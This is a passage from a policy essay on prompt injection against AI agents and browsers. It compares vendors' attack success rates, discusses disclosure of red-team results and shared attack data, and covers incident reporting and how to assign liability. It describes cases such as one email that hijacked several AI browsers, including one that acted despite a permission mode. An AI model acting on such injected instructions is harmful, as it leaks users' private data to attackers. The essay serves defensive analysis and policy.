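OpenAI has since published more, but its results are still hard to compare with other companies' tests. In August, it reported that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, as run by Anthropic, the order was reversed, with Luna more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. Both results may be correct, because the attacks were different, but a buyer who saw only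 one would misjudge how the models compare in the other.

Accurate figures can be repeated without the conditions under which they hold. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* leads with an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios, and explains further down that this applies only with two additional layers of protection. A useful disclosure would therefore give the surface tested, the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. It would also give both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios with at least one success, because a low average can hide a scenario in which attacks often work.

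Publishing test results can put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 31.5% is the highest rate in the table, but Anthropic also tested the most surfaces and used adaptive attackers. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can avoid bad publicity by staying silent, so the requirement to disclose should apply to all competitors. Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever test everyone publishes. Testers should therefore keep some attacks secret, as NIST did with face checks, and replace a test once models pass it easily.

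### Report incidents and share attack data

An attack that works on one model may also work on many others. The Gray Swan competition's organisers therefore had to decide who should see the more than 8,000 successful attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The British and American government AI institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a downloadable model, but on none of the closed commercial models.

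This is a sensible compromise, with two weaknesses. The 95 public attacks are harmless to users of the closed models the organisers tested, but perhaps not to people who run Qwen. The policy also keeps some of the most useful data from companies that need it. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, yet Anthropic's competitors didn't receive them. The organisers offer to run their full benchmark on request, so a competitor could learn how vulnerable its model is. The government institutes could also warn every affected developer.

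Disclosure can help attackers, especially because developers can't fix prompt injection with a single patch, as they can with an ordinary bug. Researchers therefore usually tell the developer first and publish later. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* includes a timeline of the company's dealings with Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a researcher's account of this work, adds that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations in its own browser, Atlas. Brave makes a competing browser, but if the account is right, publication helped a company that wasn't the original target.

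Researchers can usually explain how an attack works and what it achieved without publishing text that others can copy. OpenAI has a good reason to keep GPT-Red private, since it is a tool for breaking other companies' agents. But this means outsiders can't repeat the test behind Astra's 99.79%. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model. A government institute could run GPT-Red and publish only the results.

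Incident reports should also cover serious flaws that researchers find before criminals do. EU law wouldn't require a report on a flaw like EchoLeak, but other developers could still learn from such a report.

### Place the loss on whoever can best limit it

A stranger who steals data through an AI assistant is to blame but often can't be found. A court could order a known sender, such as Alibaba Cloud in the earlier case, to pay for any harm its prompts caused. If no sender can be made to pay, the victim bears the loss unless a law or contract shifts it to someone else.

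Developers often ask users to take precautions. For Atlas, OpenAI recommended staying logged out of websites where possible, checking each confirmation request carefully and avoiding broad instructions. This is good advice, but most users would struggle to follow it. VentureBeat reports that Willison thinks it unfair to expect ordinary people to watch for signs of an attack. *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (Zahn, 2026) describes a single email that hijacked five AI browsers, and reports that with Claude the attack succeeded even in the mode that asks for permission before acting.

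Relying on users to check their assistant's actions is also an inefficient way to prevent harm. If a million users each spent one minute a day checking, that would take almost 17,000 hours a day. The assistant's maker could protect all of them by writing one rule against sending private files to unknown addresses.

The Public Voice places primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI. The OECD's phrase "ability to act" is more useful for dividing that responsibility among several companies. The model's developer controls its training and the accuracy of its published test results. The app's maker decides which tools the model can use, and an employer decides whether to use the app for sensitive tasks such as hiring. Each should bear the losses it could have prevented at reasonable cost, and none should be able to use contracts to shift those losses to someone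 who can't inspect or change the system.

Users can also affect the risk, for example by turning off a safeguard. That is a fair reason to reduce compensation if the warning was clear and the safeguard worked, but not if the product interrupted people so often that turning the safeguard off was the only practical way to work. Dividing the loss also requires evidence of what went wrong. The company that runs the assistant usually controls the logs, so if it hasn't kept them, a court should assume that the missing evidence would have helped the victim.

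Full liability could bankrupt a small app maker after one bad attack. Insurance would spread that risk, and insurers would have a reason to ask for test results and limits on the system's authority before offering a policy. If no insurer will cover a product at a price its maker can afford, the product's expected losses may exceed its value. But insurers may also refuse because they have too little data, which is another reason to share incident reports.

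### Refuse uses whose residual risk nobody can bear

Even a well-tested agent with limited authority poses some risk after all chosen defences are in place. If this residual risk is too high, David C suggests not using a language model. The Universal Guidelines require an institution to shut down a system that people can no longer control.

Judgements of this kind can go out of date quickly. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) expected that browser extensions with AI agents could not be built safely. By the following summer, he thought developers were making attacks much harder through the way they trained their models. Anthropic has since made its extension available to all paying customers, after tests in which 0% to 0.3% of attacks on its newer models succeeded with all safeguards on. A permanent ban in 2025 would have kept a useful product from people who were willing to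 accept its risks.

A refusal should therefore apply to a particular use and have a review date. The severity of a single failure matters most. A shop can absorb a few false refunds, but a hospital can't make leaked psychiatric records private again, and the patients who would suffer never agreed to the risk. Average losses are a poor guide in such cases. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1,000 independent attacks on Astra, each with a 0.21% chance of success, have an 88% chance of producing at least one breach. The actual chance may be lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak spots. To keep the chance of any breach below 1%, the success rate per attack would have to be about 0.001% or lower. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test attacks without one success, and the result would hold only for similar attacks.

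A hospital that can't get such evidence can still use a language model in a way that doesn't require it. The model could draft replies to patients' messages without access to anyone's records, while staff look up the private details themselves. This would take longer, but a deceptive email couldn't make the model reveal records it can't access.
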